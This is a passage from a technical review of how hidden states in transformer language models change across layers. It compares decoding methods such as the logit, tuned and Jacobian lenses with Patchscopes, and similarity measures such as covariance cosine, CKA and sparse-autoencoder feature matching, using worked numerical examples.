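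The findings may not apply to the early states of ordinary text. Visual tokens at the input mostly resembled text states from middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, and then changed little through much of the model. Text states changed quickly, and their cosine similarity to their own input often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. The image encoder has already combined information from across the picture, whereas a text token starts without any context.

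### Continuing from a state in another prompt

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) can be used on text states directly. The method runs the model on a source prompt and saves one hidden state. It then runs the model on a second prompt containing a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's state at some layer with the saved one, and lets the model continue. The second prompt determines what is tested. For example, "The largest city in x" tests whether the saved state identifies a country well enough for the model to name its largest city.

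If the saved state is reinserted at the layer it came from, the layers above it receive the kind of input they normally process. They can read its features along whatever directions the model uses at that depth, so the method needs no fitted translation.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B and had the model generate a description from it. From layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. From layer 4 it described a title held by female sovereigns, from layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and from layer 6 Diana herself. None of these descriptions is a next-word prediction. They match what detokenization should look like, with the state first representing "Wales" and then taking in earlier words.

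Patchscopes also uses a prompt that repeats words, "cat → cat; hello → hello; x", to recover the model's next-word prediction from intermediate states. In the first ten layers of four models, the prompt did about as well as the logit lens and a fitted map did slightly better, but all three were poor. From layer 10 upwards, the prompt beat both. The fitted map minimised squared error, as in Yom Din and colleagues' method, so the result doesn't show that Patchscopes beats a tuned lens trained on KL divergence.

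Patchscopes may have read the early states correctly despite its low scores there. If a state represents the current token, a prompt that repeats words should return that token, which the test would count as an error.

The receiving pass can contribute knowledge. If the saved state encodes Japan and the second prompt is about currency, the layers after the insertion can supply "yen" even if the state contained nothing about money. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the answer can be decoded with help from the later computation. They also suspect that the placeholder sometimes contaminates longer descriptions, because new tokens can still attend to the placeholder's original state in the layers below the insertion.

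*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the answers depend on the hidden state. The receiving model got the original text instead and answered the same questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline averaged 64% accuracy over six tasks, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. A related method, which trains the receiving model to answer questions about states from every position, also scored 64%. Good scores on such tasks therefore don't show that a method reveals anything about the model beyond its input text.

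Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from a single hidden state, and a state from the first 15 layers was enough. Answers based on the reconstructed text matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks. When the receiving model contained facts that the original model lacked, its answers often drew on those facts. These results weaken Patchscopes as evidence of what knowledge a model contains, but they support the idea that early and middle states preserve much of the input.

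### States that hold both

Those who favour a translation can reply that some fairly early states do contain information about the output. The clearest case is BERT, where Yom Din and colleagues' map recovered some of the final choices from layer 3 onwards, even though the current word was a blank. Patchscopes also succeeded from layer 10, which shows that many states represent the coming word well before the last layer, in a form the model's own later layers can use.

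The logit lens can misread a state both because the state still holds the current word and because the prediction lies along a direction the unembedding doesn't read. Suppose the unembedding reads the cat score from the first of three coordinates and the dog score from the second. The current token, "dog", contributes 3 to the second coordinate. The model has also begun to predict "cat", but has stored this prediction as a 1 in the third coordinate, and later layers will move it to the first. The state is (0, 3, 1), so the logit lens returns "dog". A matrix that clears the second coordinate and copies the third to the first gives (1, 0, 1), which decodes to "cat".

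The mixture probably changes with depth. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Patchscopes to extract facts about a subject from GPT-J, an older open model. Patchscopes outperformed a trained probe most consistently in the early layers, and almost all the cases where it did worse were in late layers. The researchers suggest that by then the states have shifted towards the next word, which makes the subject's other properties harder for the model to use.

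## How much the representation changes from layer to layer

Researchers can also compare the hidden states of two layers without decoding either into words. Such comparisons usually show a lot of change, but it is hard to tell what kind. A feature may have moved to a new direction, or it may have kept its direction and grown weaker while a new feature appeared. Only a change of direction counts as representational drift, but many of the measurements respond to both.

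### Comparing how the states vary

Belrose and colleagues compare layers by their covariance matrices. The covariance matrix of a layer is a table with one row and one column per coordinate of the hidden state. Each entry on the diagonal is the variance of one coordinate, or how much it varies from token to token. The other entries record which coordinates tend to rise and fall together. To compare two such tables, A and B, they multiply matching entries, add up the products and divide by the sizes of the tables:

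$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\langle A,B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}=\frac{\sum_{ij}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}B_{ij}^2}}.$$

This quantity, the Frobenius cosine, is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each written out as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other, so it is unaffected by the overall growth of hidden states with depth.

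In Pythia 12B, the first comparison mostly reflected two coordinates that appear at layer 4 and have such large variance that they dominate the whole table. After Belrose and colleagues removed them, the similarity between layers declined smoothly with the distance between them. They also found that the covariance at the final layer often differs sharply from that of the layers before it. This is a particular problem for the logit lens, because even a state from shortly before the end may differ from the unembedding's usual input.

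### A few coordinates that dominate the comparison

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) named such coordinates "rogue dimensions" in *All Bark and No Bite*. They studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and found that between one and five of each model's 768 coordinates dominated the usual similarity measures. These coordinates have very high variance and lie far from zero. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

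One such coordinate can make any two states look alike. The vectors (1, 0, 100) and (0, 1, 100) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, which falls to 0 if we delete the third coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel computed the similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, with and without the dominant coordinates. In GPT-2's last layer, the similarities computed without three of these coordinates explained only 23% of the variation in the original ones. In XLNet's last layer, those computed without a single coordinate explained 3%. At GPT-2's input embeddings, those computed without three coordinates explained more than 99%, so the problem develops with depth.

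The rogue dimensions that dominated similarity scores did not dominate the models' predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured the KL divergence of the output, the largest effects often came from other coordinates. Belrose and colleagues cite other work in which removing an outlier direction badly damaged a model, so rogue dimensions can affect a model's behaviour, but they can contribute far more to similarity scores. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the states before comparing them, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After this step, similarities between words matched human judgments better, and the apparent decline in quality in the later layers disappeared.

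A rogue dimension distorts a covariance comparison even more, because the Frobenius cosine multiplies variances, which are already squared quantities. Suppose two layers share a rogue dimension with variance 10,000 and also have 1,000 ordinary coordinates. Only the first 500 ordinary coordinates vary in one layer and only the last 500 in the other, each with variance 1. The similarity is 0.999995, but it would be 0 without the rogue dimension. It was therefore essential to remove the two outliers in Pythia 12B.

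### Why a change in covariance need not be a moving feature

Even without rogue dimensions, a low similarity doesn't show that features have moved. Take a residual stream with two coordinates, where the first represents the topic of the text and the second its grammar. In an early layer, the topic coordinate has variance 4 and the grammar coordinate variance 1. In a later layer, the variances are 1 and 4. The covariance matrices are diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4), with zeros off the diagonal, and their similarity is

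$$\frac{4\cdot 1+1\cdot 4}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt{17}}=\frac{8}{17}\approx 0.47.$$

Both features still point in the same directions as before. The topic feature has become weaker and the grammar feature stronger, but a decoder that read the topic from the first coordinate would still work. Rotating the early states by 90 degrees would produce the same two matrices and the same similarity of 0.47, even though every feature would have moved and the decoder would fail.

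Comparing covariance matrices can also miss a rotation. If two coordinates vary independently with variance 1, their covariance matrix is the identity and stays the identity after any rotation, so the similarity is 1 even if every feature has turned by 90 degrees. The comparison also ignores a constant offset, which can distort the logit lens's output, because computing a covariance subtracts the mean.

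The smooth decline in Pythia 12B therefore shows that the pattern of variation changes gradually with depth. The decline fits equally well with a slow rotation of all features or with fixed features whose strengths slowly change as the model drops information about the current token and adds information about the next.

### Moving a translator to another layer

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether a tuned lens translator fitted at one layer works at another. They took the translator from layer ℓ, applied it to states from layer ℓ′ and measured the increase in prediction loss:

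$$\mathrm{penalty}(\ell\to\ell')=\mathrm{loss}(\text{translator }\ell\text{ on layer }\ell')-\mathrm{loss}(\text{translator }\ell\text{ on layer }\ell).$$

In Pythia 12B, these transfer penalties were mostly low, especially between nearby layers. A single correction therefore remains usable over a range of depths, which would be surprising if every layer rearranged its features differently. Pairs of layers with less similar covariances tended to have higher penalties, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity. Some correlation is expected, since neighbouring layers are more alike in most respects than distant ones.

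The test improves on covariance by ignoring changes that don't affect the output, but it can show a penalty even when no features have moved. Suppose layers 10 and 20 use identical directions, but layer 10 contains less information about the next word, and the lowest possible translator loss is 3.5 at layer 10 and 2.5 at layer 20. If the layer 20 translator reaches its minimum, moving it to layer 10 must raise its loss by at least 1. Moving the layer 10 translator to layer 20 might leave its loss unchanged or even lower it. Subtracting the loss of layer ℓ′'s own translator instead would remove this effect.

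The same weakness makes it harder to interpret an asymmetry that Belrose and colleagues found. Penalties were higher when a translator from a layer with rogue dimensions was applied to states from a layer without them than in the reverse case. A translator may learn to depend on coordinates that are almost always large, for example by using them as an extra constant, and then fail when those large values are missing. But the layers without rogue dimensions in Pythia 12B are also the earliest ones. The transfers with higher penalties therefore run from late layers to early ones, where fewer layers have added information about the output to the states. Both effects probably contribute to the asymmetry.

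### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids coordinates altogether by comparing how states relate to one another. Suppose that a researcher runs N texts through a model and writes the states from one layer as a matrix X, with one row per text, after subtracting the mean of each column. The table $XX^\top$ then contains the dot product of every pair of texts. CKA is the cosine similarity between two layers' tables. In its linear form, this is equal to

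$$\mathrm{CKA}(X_1,X_2)=\frac{\|X_2^\top X_1\|_F^2}{\|X_1^\top X_1\|_F\,\|X_2^\top X_2\|_F}.$$

Rotating all states by a matrix R replaces X with XR. Since $RR^\top$ is the identity, $(XR)(XR)^\top = XX^\top$, and the table of dot products doesn't change. The CKA between a layer and a rotated copy of it is therefore always 1. This means CKA can't detect a pure change of basis, which is the simplest form of the drift that the tuned lens is meant to correct. However, a CKA below 1 shows that a rotation can't be the whole explanation.

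A small example shows how the two measures differ. Each text has four independent features, a, b, c and d, each equally likely to be +1 or −1.

| Early state | Late state | What has changed | Covariance similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2a, b) | (a, 2b) | Strengths of the features | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| (2a, b) | (−b, 2a) | Directions of the features | 0.47 | 1 |
| (a, b) | (−b, a) | Directions of the features | 1 | 1 |
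| (a, b) | (c, d) | New features have replaced the old | 1 | 0 |

Identifying the change requires both columns. A low covariance similarity together with a CKA near 1 would be good evidence of a rotation, at least for the features with the largest variance.

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, used CKA to find the layers where representations change most. They took the state at the last token of each text and averaged the CKA between each layer and its neighbours. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the largest changes came between the 8th and 14th layers, and the similarity stayed high from about the 15th layer on. The pattern was much the same across five datasets, from maths problems to general instructions, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.95 between datasets. In other models, the largest changes came at other depths.

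Since a rotation can't lower CKA, the representation must have changed in some other way between the 8th and 14th layers, such as in which features are present or how strong they are. The high similarity in the later layers could mean that feature directions are stable there or that they are all rotating together.

CKA also gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance. Liu and colleagues traced most of the change in LLaMA2-7B-Chat to the second and third principal components, the directions of greatest variation after the first. The first component hardly changed. When they included the top ten components, the pattern no longer matched the CKA curve. So the change points describe a few strong directions out of thousands, and the rest could behave quite differently. These few directions do affect behaviour, because when they removed the top three components at a change-point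 layer, the model began to give reasons for and against each option in a multiple-choice question.

### Following the direction of a single concept

To measure how a feature's direction changes with depth, a researcher has to identify the same feature at two layers and compare its directions. One method finds a concept's direction by taking the average state for texts that express the concept and subtracting the average for matched texts that don't. *Geometric Evolution Maps* applies this method separately at each layer, using the state at the last token. For each concept, it divides the network into regions around the depths where the two groups of texts are furthest apart. It then compares the concept's direction at the start and end of the concept's main region.

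Across 493 combinations of concept and model, the average cosine was 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees, and the cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of cases. Estimation error can't explain this, because the study's noise check gave a cosine of 0.970. The directions seem to become steadier at the end of a region but still change. Where a further layer was available, the average cosine for the step to it was 0.828.

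*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports a similar decline for steering directions in four models with 28 to 34 layers. The cosine between versions of the same direction was about 0.5 when they were two layers apart, and close to that of random vectors when they were eight layers apart. This is roughly what we'd expect if every two layers turned the direction towards a part of the space it hadn't used before. The cosines would then multiply, and four two-layer steps at 0.5 each would give about 0.06. One kind of direction, labelled RISK-PERSONA, was much more stable, with a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16 layers.

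The study interprets the decline as a rotation of the whole frame, because each direction changed from layer to layer while the relations between directions at the same layer stayed stable. A shared rotation would produce this pattern, but two related concepts could also keep a similar angle if later layers added new content for both, since the additions would probably overlap.

Some directions change more slowly. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors for four kinds of cue in a prompt, each taken from a layer chosen for that cue. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, even though they were for different cues and their layers ranged from 12 to 41, a span covering most of the model. The fourth vector did not align with them, and smaller models showed no consistent alignment. It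 isn't clear how typical these slowly changing directions are.

A low cosine can also occur when a feature hasn't moved. Suppose the difference between the representations of texts with and without a concept is (1, 0) at an early layer. Later layers preserve this component and add something computed from it along the second coordinate, making the total difference (1, 3). The cosine between the early and late differences is 1/√10, or about 0.32. That's about as low as the average in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, yet the original feature hasn't moved. If the feature had instead rotated by the same angle, the late difference would be (0.32, 0.95), with the same cosine.

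Before any rescaling, the component of the late difference along the early direction is still 1 if the model has only added content, but 0.32 if the feature has turned. Cosines lose this distinction because they divide by length. Hidden states generally grow with depth, so we should expect cosines to fall even in a model that never turns a feature.

### Matching features between neighbouring layers

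A concept chosen by a researcher may combine several of the model's own features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find those features without choosing them in advance. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i z_i(h)\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature i, $z_i(h)$ is its strength in state h, and most strengths are zero. Researchers usually train one SAE per layer and then match features between layers by the cosine of their directions.

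Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted how many features have no match in the next layer with a cosine of at least 0.3:

| Step | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to layer 1 | 86.8% unmatched | 82.8% unmatched |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 16.0% unmatched | 51.9% unmatched |
| Later steps | 60–70% of features persist | Under 5% unmatched |

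Cho and colleagues attribute the large change at the start to the model adding context, since layer 0 mostly represents which token is present. This agrees with nostalgebraist's finding that GPT-2's input token drops far down the ranking after one layer. Features that respond to a single word persisted more than others, which suggests that the model carries part of the input forward in a stable form.

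They also compared the 50 main directions of each layer's dictionary. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), GPT-2 scored 0.26 at the first step and above 0.9 afterwards. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.23 at the first step and averaged only 0.51 in its later layers, even though nearly all of its features had a match there. So the set of main directions can change considerably even when most individual features have a match.

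Two earlier studies of the same model family also found more change in the early layers. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (*Mechanistic Permutability*, 2024) paired the features of neighbouring Gemma 2 layers one to one and had a language model compare their written descriptions. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the first layers, and the number that did began to rise after layer 10. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, 2025) looked for each feature's origin in the previous layer's state and in the attention and MLP updates. After about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, fewer features came from the MLP alone and more came directly from the previous layer.

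Laptev and colleagues also tested whether matching directions were causally linked. They removed the closest match from the earlier state or update and measured whether the later feature switched off. Removing the closest match was more effective at switching it off than removing a random one of the five closest. This makes it more plausible that the matches are one feature persisting from layer to layer.

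High persistence between neighbouring layers is consistent with the rapid decline in steering directions. A cosine of 0.3 allows a turn of more than 70 degrees in one layer, and a cosine of 0.8 per layer can leave only 0.17 after eight layers. A feature can therefore pass every one-layer comparison and still point in an almost unrelated direction by the end of the network.

Unmatched features are also weak evidence that the representation changed between layers, because two SAEs can disagree even about the same states, as the title of Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) indicates. Some features would lack a match even if nothing changed between layers. Balagansky and colleagues attribute their matching failures in the early layers mainly to differences in how many features the SAEs activate at once, not to the model. A useful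 baseline would be the share of unmatched features between two SAEs trained separately on the same layer.

### Features that arise from combinations

The cosine between two features is also weak evidence of whether one helps produce the other. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of three features: one in the state after a layer, one in the next layer's MLP update, and one in the resulting state. They then removed the update feature and measured how much the resulting feature changed, counting an effect of at least two standard deviations as strong.

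One study found 38,125 strong effects between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. In 88.0% of these, neither the earlier feature nor the update feature had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the result. With a threshold of 0.4, this was still true of 62.1%. The finding was much weaker in a partial check on Gemma-3-4B, where the figures were 53.6% at 0.7 and 18.9% at 0.4. The difference may be due to the size of the model, the layers or the training of the SAEs.

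The earlier feature often controls the update. In a smaller test of 4,096 pairs, removing the earlier feature strongly changed the update feature in 91.9% of pairs. The layer therefore seems to detect one feature and write in a different direction in response. A model would do this to compute a new concept, such as "Paris" from "France", but also to move "France" to a new direction. We can't distinguish these cases by measuring cause and effect unless we also know whether the two features mean the same thing.

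### One dictionary for every layer

Training a single SAE on all layers avoids having to match separate dictionaries. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, did this mainly with Pythia models. Most features were active at several layers over 10 million tokens, but for any one token a feature was usually active at only one layer. The spread over layers for a single token was about 1% to 10% of the spread for the same feature over all tokens. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and then stay on, because the residual stream preserves whatever the layers write to it.

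The same direction can be useful at different depths without carrying information continuously between them. One explanation is that the model keeps the information but moves it to other directions. Lawson and colleagues tested this by passing the states through published tuned lens translators before the sparse autoencoder (SAE). If a linear correction at each layer undid the movement, features should have stayed active over many more layers. For single tokens, features were active over somewhat more layers, but the overall finding did not change.

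That result is evidence against the idea that layers differ mainly by a simple change of basis, but it isn't decisive. The translators only have to match the final output, so they may scramble or discard features that don't affect it. The SAE also keeps only the 32 strongest features for each state, so a feature could drop off the list because new ones were stronger, even if its own strength and direction stayed constant.

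Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a variant that suits the question better. A crosscoder reads several layers at once and gives each feature one strength but a separate direction at each layer. The general loss, as another note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives it, is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_m\|x^m-\hat x^m\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_m\|W^m_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|\Big],$$

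where m runs over the layers, $x^m$ is the state at layer m, $\hat x^m$ is its reconstruction, $f_i$ is the strength of feature i, and $W^m_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ is the feature's direction at layer m. The last term penalises the use of many features, with a weight of λ.

Because a feature's strength is shared across layers, a crosscoder can identify the feature by the texts it responds to, even if its direction changes completely. A researcher could then compare the directions layer by layer. But if "France" at an early layer always leads to "Paris" at a later one, the crosscoder can merge them into one feature with two directions, and an answer the model computed would look like a feature whose direction had changed. The merged feature has the same penalty as two separate features of equal strength, and merging frees a place in the dictionary for another feature.

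### How to tell a rotation from a changing mix

A better test would start with features that researchers have identified by their meaning at both depths. They could estimate each feature's early and late directions, fit a single rotation to half of the features, and use it to predict the late directions of the other half. If all the features rotate together, the prediction should succeed and the angles between features should stay the same. If only the features' strengths change, each feature's late direction should match its early one without any rotation. If each feature changes direction independently, the rotation should fail on the held-out half. Oskin's rotation, which captured only 38% of the change in a set of small models, is the closest result so far, but Oskin fitted it to whole states rather than to individual features.

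The residual stream also offers a way to detect a real move, which a cosine can't do. To move "France" to a new direction, the model has to cancel the old version as well as write the new one. Researchers could therefore measure the strength of "France" along its original direction, without rescaling, and check whether it falls as the new version grows. If it stays the same, the model has added something new and left the old feature in place. To confirm a move, they could delete "France" from its old direction at two points. Deleting it just before the change should prevent the new version from appearing, while deleting it just after should have little effect.

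## Why the fixed decoder works on some models and fails on others

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo have very similar architectures. Both normalise before each layer and add every update to a plain residual stream. Yet the unembedding gives sensible words for many of GPT-2's layers but almost none of GPT-Neo's.

Ordinary training allows either outcome, because the loss depends only on the final state. For example, nostalgebraist's imaginary model, with a rotation at every layer, would have exactly the same loss as GPT-2. Whether the fixed decoder works must therefore depend on details of design or training that the loss doesn't determine. Researchers have suggested several, but they have mostly compared finished models that differ in many ways at once, so their explanations are still largely conjecture.

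### One token matrix or two

One candidate is weight tying, which means using the same matrix as both embedding and unembedding. Tying might seem likely to keep the whole stream close to the output's format. The settings of real models don't support this:

| Model | Embedding and unembedding | Logit lens before the late layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Same matrix | Often sensible after the first few layers |
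| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Same matrix | Nothing interpretable before layer 21 on one passage |
| Gemma-2-2B | Same matrix | No correct answers through layer 15 |
| Pythia | Separate matrices | Less accurate than the tuned lens at every depth |

Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared two versions of the open model OLMo-1B that have the same core architecture, only one of which ties its embedding and unembedding matrices. After they fitted the best linear map between the sets of token vectors, the tied matrix had an average cosine of 0.719 with the other version's unembedding and 0.525 with its embedding. When they trained a tied model themselves, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. Training therefore shapes the token vectors in a tied matrix mainly for output,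 even though the first layer also takes them as input.

They also trained tuned lenses on both versions. At the input layer, the lens's predictions were about 9.2 bits from the final output in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one, and the gap narrowed with depth. Taken at face value, this means tying makes early states harder to decode.

Part of the gap may come from how the lenses were fitted, though. A tuned lens starts identical to the logit lens, which in a tied model initially favours the current token. That token is rarely the next one, so the tied model's translator had to change more in the same number of steps. A rough calculation supports this. Token frequencies in English text have an entropy of about 11 bits, and a model of this size has about 4 bits of uncertainty left per token. A translator that always returned the average frequencies would therefore be about 7 bits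 from the output, which is better than 9.2. The two OLMo models were also trained on different versions of the data, and each was trained only once.

Tying could still explain why the logit lens sometimes returns the current token. In a tied model, each token's input vector is also its row in the unembedding, so the lens returns that token if the layers leave the vector in the residual stream. This may happen in BLOOM and OPT-125M, but in GPT-2 the first layer pushes the current token far down the ranking.

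### The offset in GPT-Neo's token vectors

A more specific clue comes from the smallest GPT-Neo, whose token vectors have an average length of 11.4 but share a common component of length 11. This component makes up about 93% of the squared length, leaving a token-specific part of length √(11.4² − 11²), or about 3. GPT-2's token vectors are much less alike, with an average cosine of 0.225 in GPT-2 small.

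Write the vector for token v as $m + r_v$, where m is the common component. GPT-Neo also uses these vectors as its unembedding, so ignoring normalisation, a state x gives token v the logit

$$(m+r_v)\cdot x = m\cdot x + r_v\cdot x.$$

The term $m\cdot x$ is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. The unembedding can therefore have a large common component without affecting the model's predictions.

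The same component in a hidden state does affect the reading. The raw embedding of token i is $m + r_i$, and the part of the logit that differs between tokens is

$$r_v\cdot m + r_v\cdot r_i.$$

The second term identifies the input token, but it is only about 3 × 3 = 9 even when v is that token. The first term can be as large as 3 × 11 = 33, and it doesn't depend on the input. The decoder will therefore tend to output the token with the largest $r_v\cdot m$, whatever the input. This fits the finding that GPT-Neo's raw embeddings all decode to the same token. Layer normalisation doesn't solve the problem, since it subtracts the average of a state's coordinates, not the average state.

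It isn't clear whether this offset lasts into the middle layers, where the lens also fails. One could test this by subtracting a layer's average state, adding the average final state, and applying the unembedding. If the readings then became sensible, an offset would explain the failure at that layer.

The offset may also be evidence about weight decay, which nostalgebraist suggested keeps neighbouring layers alike. Removing the offset from GPT-Neo's token matrix would reduce the matrix's sum of squares by about 93% without changing the probabilities it produces as the decoder. Strong weight decay on the matrix should therefore have shrunk the offset, unless the early layers use it. Because the offset is still large, the decay on this matrix may have been weak or absent, but this is speculation, and we can't infer from it how the other weights were decayed.

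### Dropout and outlier coordinates

Training with dropout might help the logit lens work, but it isn't enough on its own. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training so that a network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. GPT-2's standard configuration uses a rate of 10%, while GPT-Neo uses none. A model that has to cope with missing updates might keep its predictions in a form that the unembedding can read at every layer. But Meta also trained OPT with dropout, and the logit lens fails on OPT-125M. Models can also become robust to missing parts without dropout. GPT-Neo, for example, has backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when others are removed.

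Rogue dimensions also don't reliably predict which models the logit lens fails on. They dominate the similarity measures in GPT-2's last layer, yet the lens works on that model. The important factor may be how unevenly they are spread across the layers, as Belrose and colleagues suggest, because a large value misleads the final decoder mainly when it disappears by the last layer. Testing this would require comparing the same coordinates, layer by layer, in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

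### Converting early or converting late

Another possibility is that the two models do the same conversion at different depths. Every language model has to turn a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next one. GPT-2 seems to do much of this conversion immediately. Its first MLP acts almost as an extension of the embedding, and removing it ruins the model's performance. Cho and colleagues found that after the first layer, the main directions in GPT-2 Small change little from one layer to the next.

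GPT-Neo may do more of the conversion near the end. Including its last layer in the decoder only partly helped, so that layer can't do all of the conversion, which probably takes place over several late layers.

This explanation fits more of the observations than the others, but it leaves open why one training run led to an early conversion and the other to a late one. Chance could play a part, since the logit lens also varied more than the tuned lens across separately trained Pythia models.

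### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

It is hard for a replacement to beat the logit lens on a model that the logit lens can already read. In September 2026, a self-described beginner posted a comparison of the Jacobian lens and the logit lens on the online forum LessWrong. The comparison used 60 held-out prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token that GPT-2 would produce next. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The one exception is doubtful, because the post gives the logit lens a rank of 220 at that layer and the Jacobian lens 221, and a lower rank is better.

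In GPT-2 small, the logit lens had median ranks between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens had ranks in the thousands in early layers. A simple coding error is unlikely, because the code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the Jacobian lens's matrix was set to the identity, and its derivatives agreed with numerical estimates to within one part in a million.

The first version used only 30 fitting sequences, compared with 1,000 in the original work. Refitting on 150 sequences barely changed the results. Since Gurnee and colleagues got a usable lens from ten prompts, the amount of text probably isn't the main problem.

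The choice of token positions mattered much more. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that the original recipe skips the first 16 positions of each sequence, since states near the start of a text can be unusually large and distort the average. The Jacobian lens's average early-layer rank fell from 8,320 with no positions skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32. Despite this twentyfold improvement, the logit lens still did better at every layer.

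Some of GPT-2's apparent readability near the input comes from a built-in preference for common tokens. Its final normalisation includes a learned constant, which gives each token a fixed score regardless of the text. Across 300,000 tokens, this score correlated with the logarithm of token frequency at 0.656, so both lenses favour common tokens before using any information from the state. Removing the score worsened the median rank at the first layer tested from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still did better at all 11 layers.

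A rank of 40,992 is also worse than chance. Random guessing would give a median rank of about 25,000 in a vocabulary of 50,257, so something is lowering the right token's score. Outlier coordinates are a plausible cause. In the state (2, 0, 100), for example, the first coordinate gives the score for cat, the second gives the score for dog, and the third is an outlier that the output ignores. The logit lens correctly decodes this state as cat. If an averaged Jacobian wrongly adds 0.03 times the third coordinate to the second, dog's score rises to 3, above cat's score of 2.

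One of the replication's checks also supports this. Keeping only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries made the Jacobian lens win at 7 of 11 layers, but it then returned only filler such as commas and spaces, with nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts. The remaining entries traced back to two of GPT-2's known outlier coordinates. The lens appeared to improve because the metric rewards common tokens.

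Recovering the next token is not the Jacobian lens's main purpose. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* notes that single-token versions of the lens only mildly outperform the logit lens, and that most of the advantage comes from including later tokens. However, the replication also tested predictions up to five tokens ahead, and at layer 9 of GPT-2 small the Jacobian lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance. In GPT-2 medium, the deficit was smaller, from 5.0 to 7.3 nats, and grew only with the distance of the predicted token, contrary to the post's interpretation that the gap widens with model size.

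The replication therefore gives good evidence against using the Jacobian lens to predict upcoming tokens in two small models. It didn't test whether the lens can recover intermediate concepts. *small models have a global workspace* tested this with 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. GPT-2 small answered 7 correctly and GPT-2 medium answered 15. The lens showed the intermediate concept in 5 of the 7 cases and 8 of the 15, so it recovers some information from GPT-2. But replacing the intermediate concept with another never produced the expected answer in these 22 cases. The same replacement worked in 32 of 73 cases across three Qwen3 models.

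GPT-2 may use the intermediate along directions that the lens doesn't identify, or it may reach its answers without the intermediate. The post attributes the difference to modern pretraining, because a Qwen3 model without instruction training also showed the effect. The post covers only two model families, so it can't separate the effects of data, architecture and tokenizer. It also doesn't compare the Jacobian lens with the logit lens.

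### Comparisons on newer models

Results on newer models are more favourable to the Jacobian lens. *JLence*, a personal code repository, compares it with the logit lens on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched the model's next token at least as often as the Jacobian lens did. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens matched it more often, with 10.7% agreement at layer 19 compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. The Jacobian lens also did better in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B, but the logit lens did better in later layers.

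The choice of text matters too. On a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" between 2nd and 4th at layers 7 to 13 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the logit lens, it didn't appear until about layer 22. The Jacobian lens was no better than the logit lens on ordinary text in this model, but it did much better on this question with a hidden step, though this was a single prompt.

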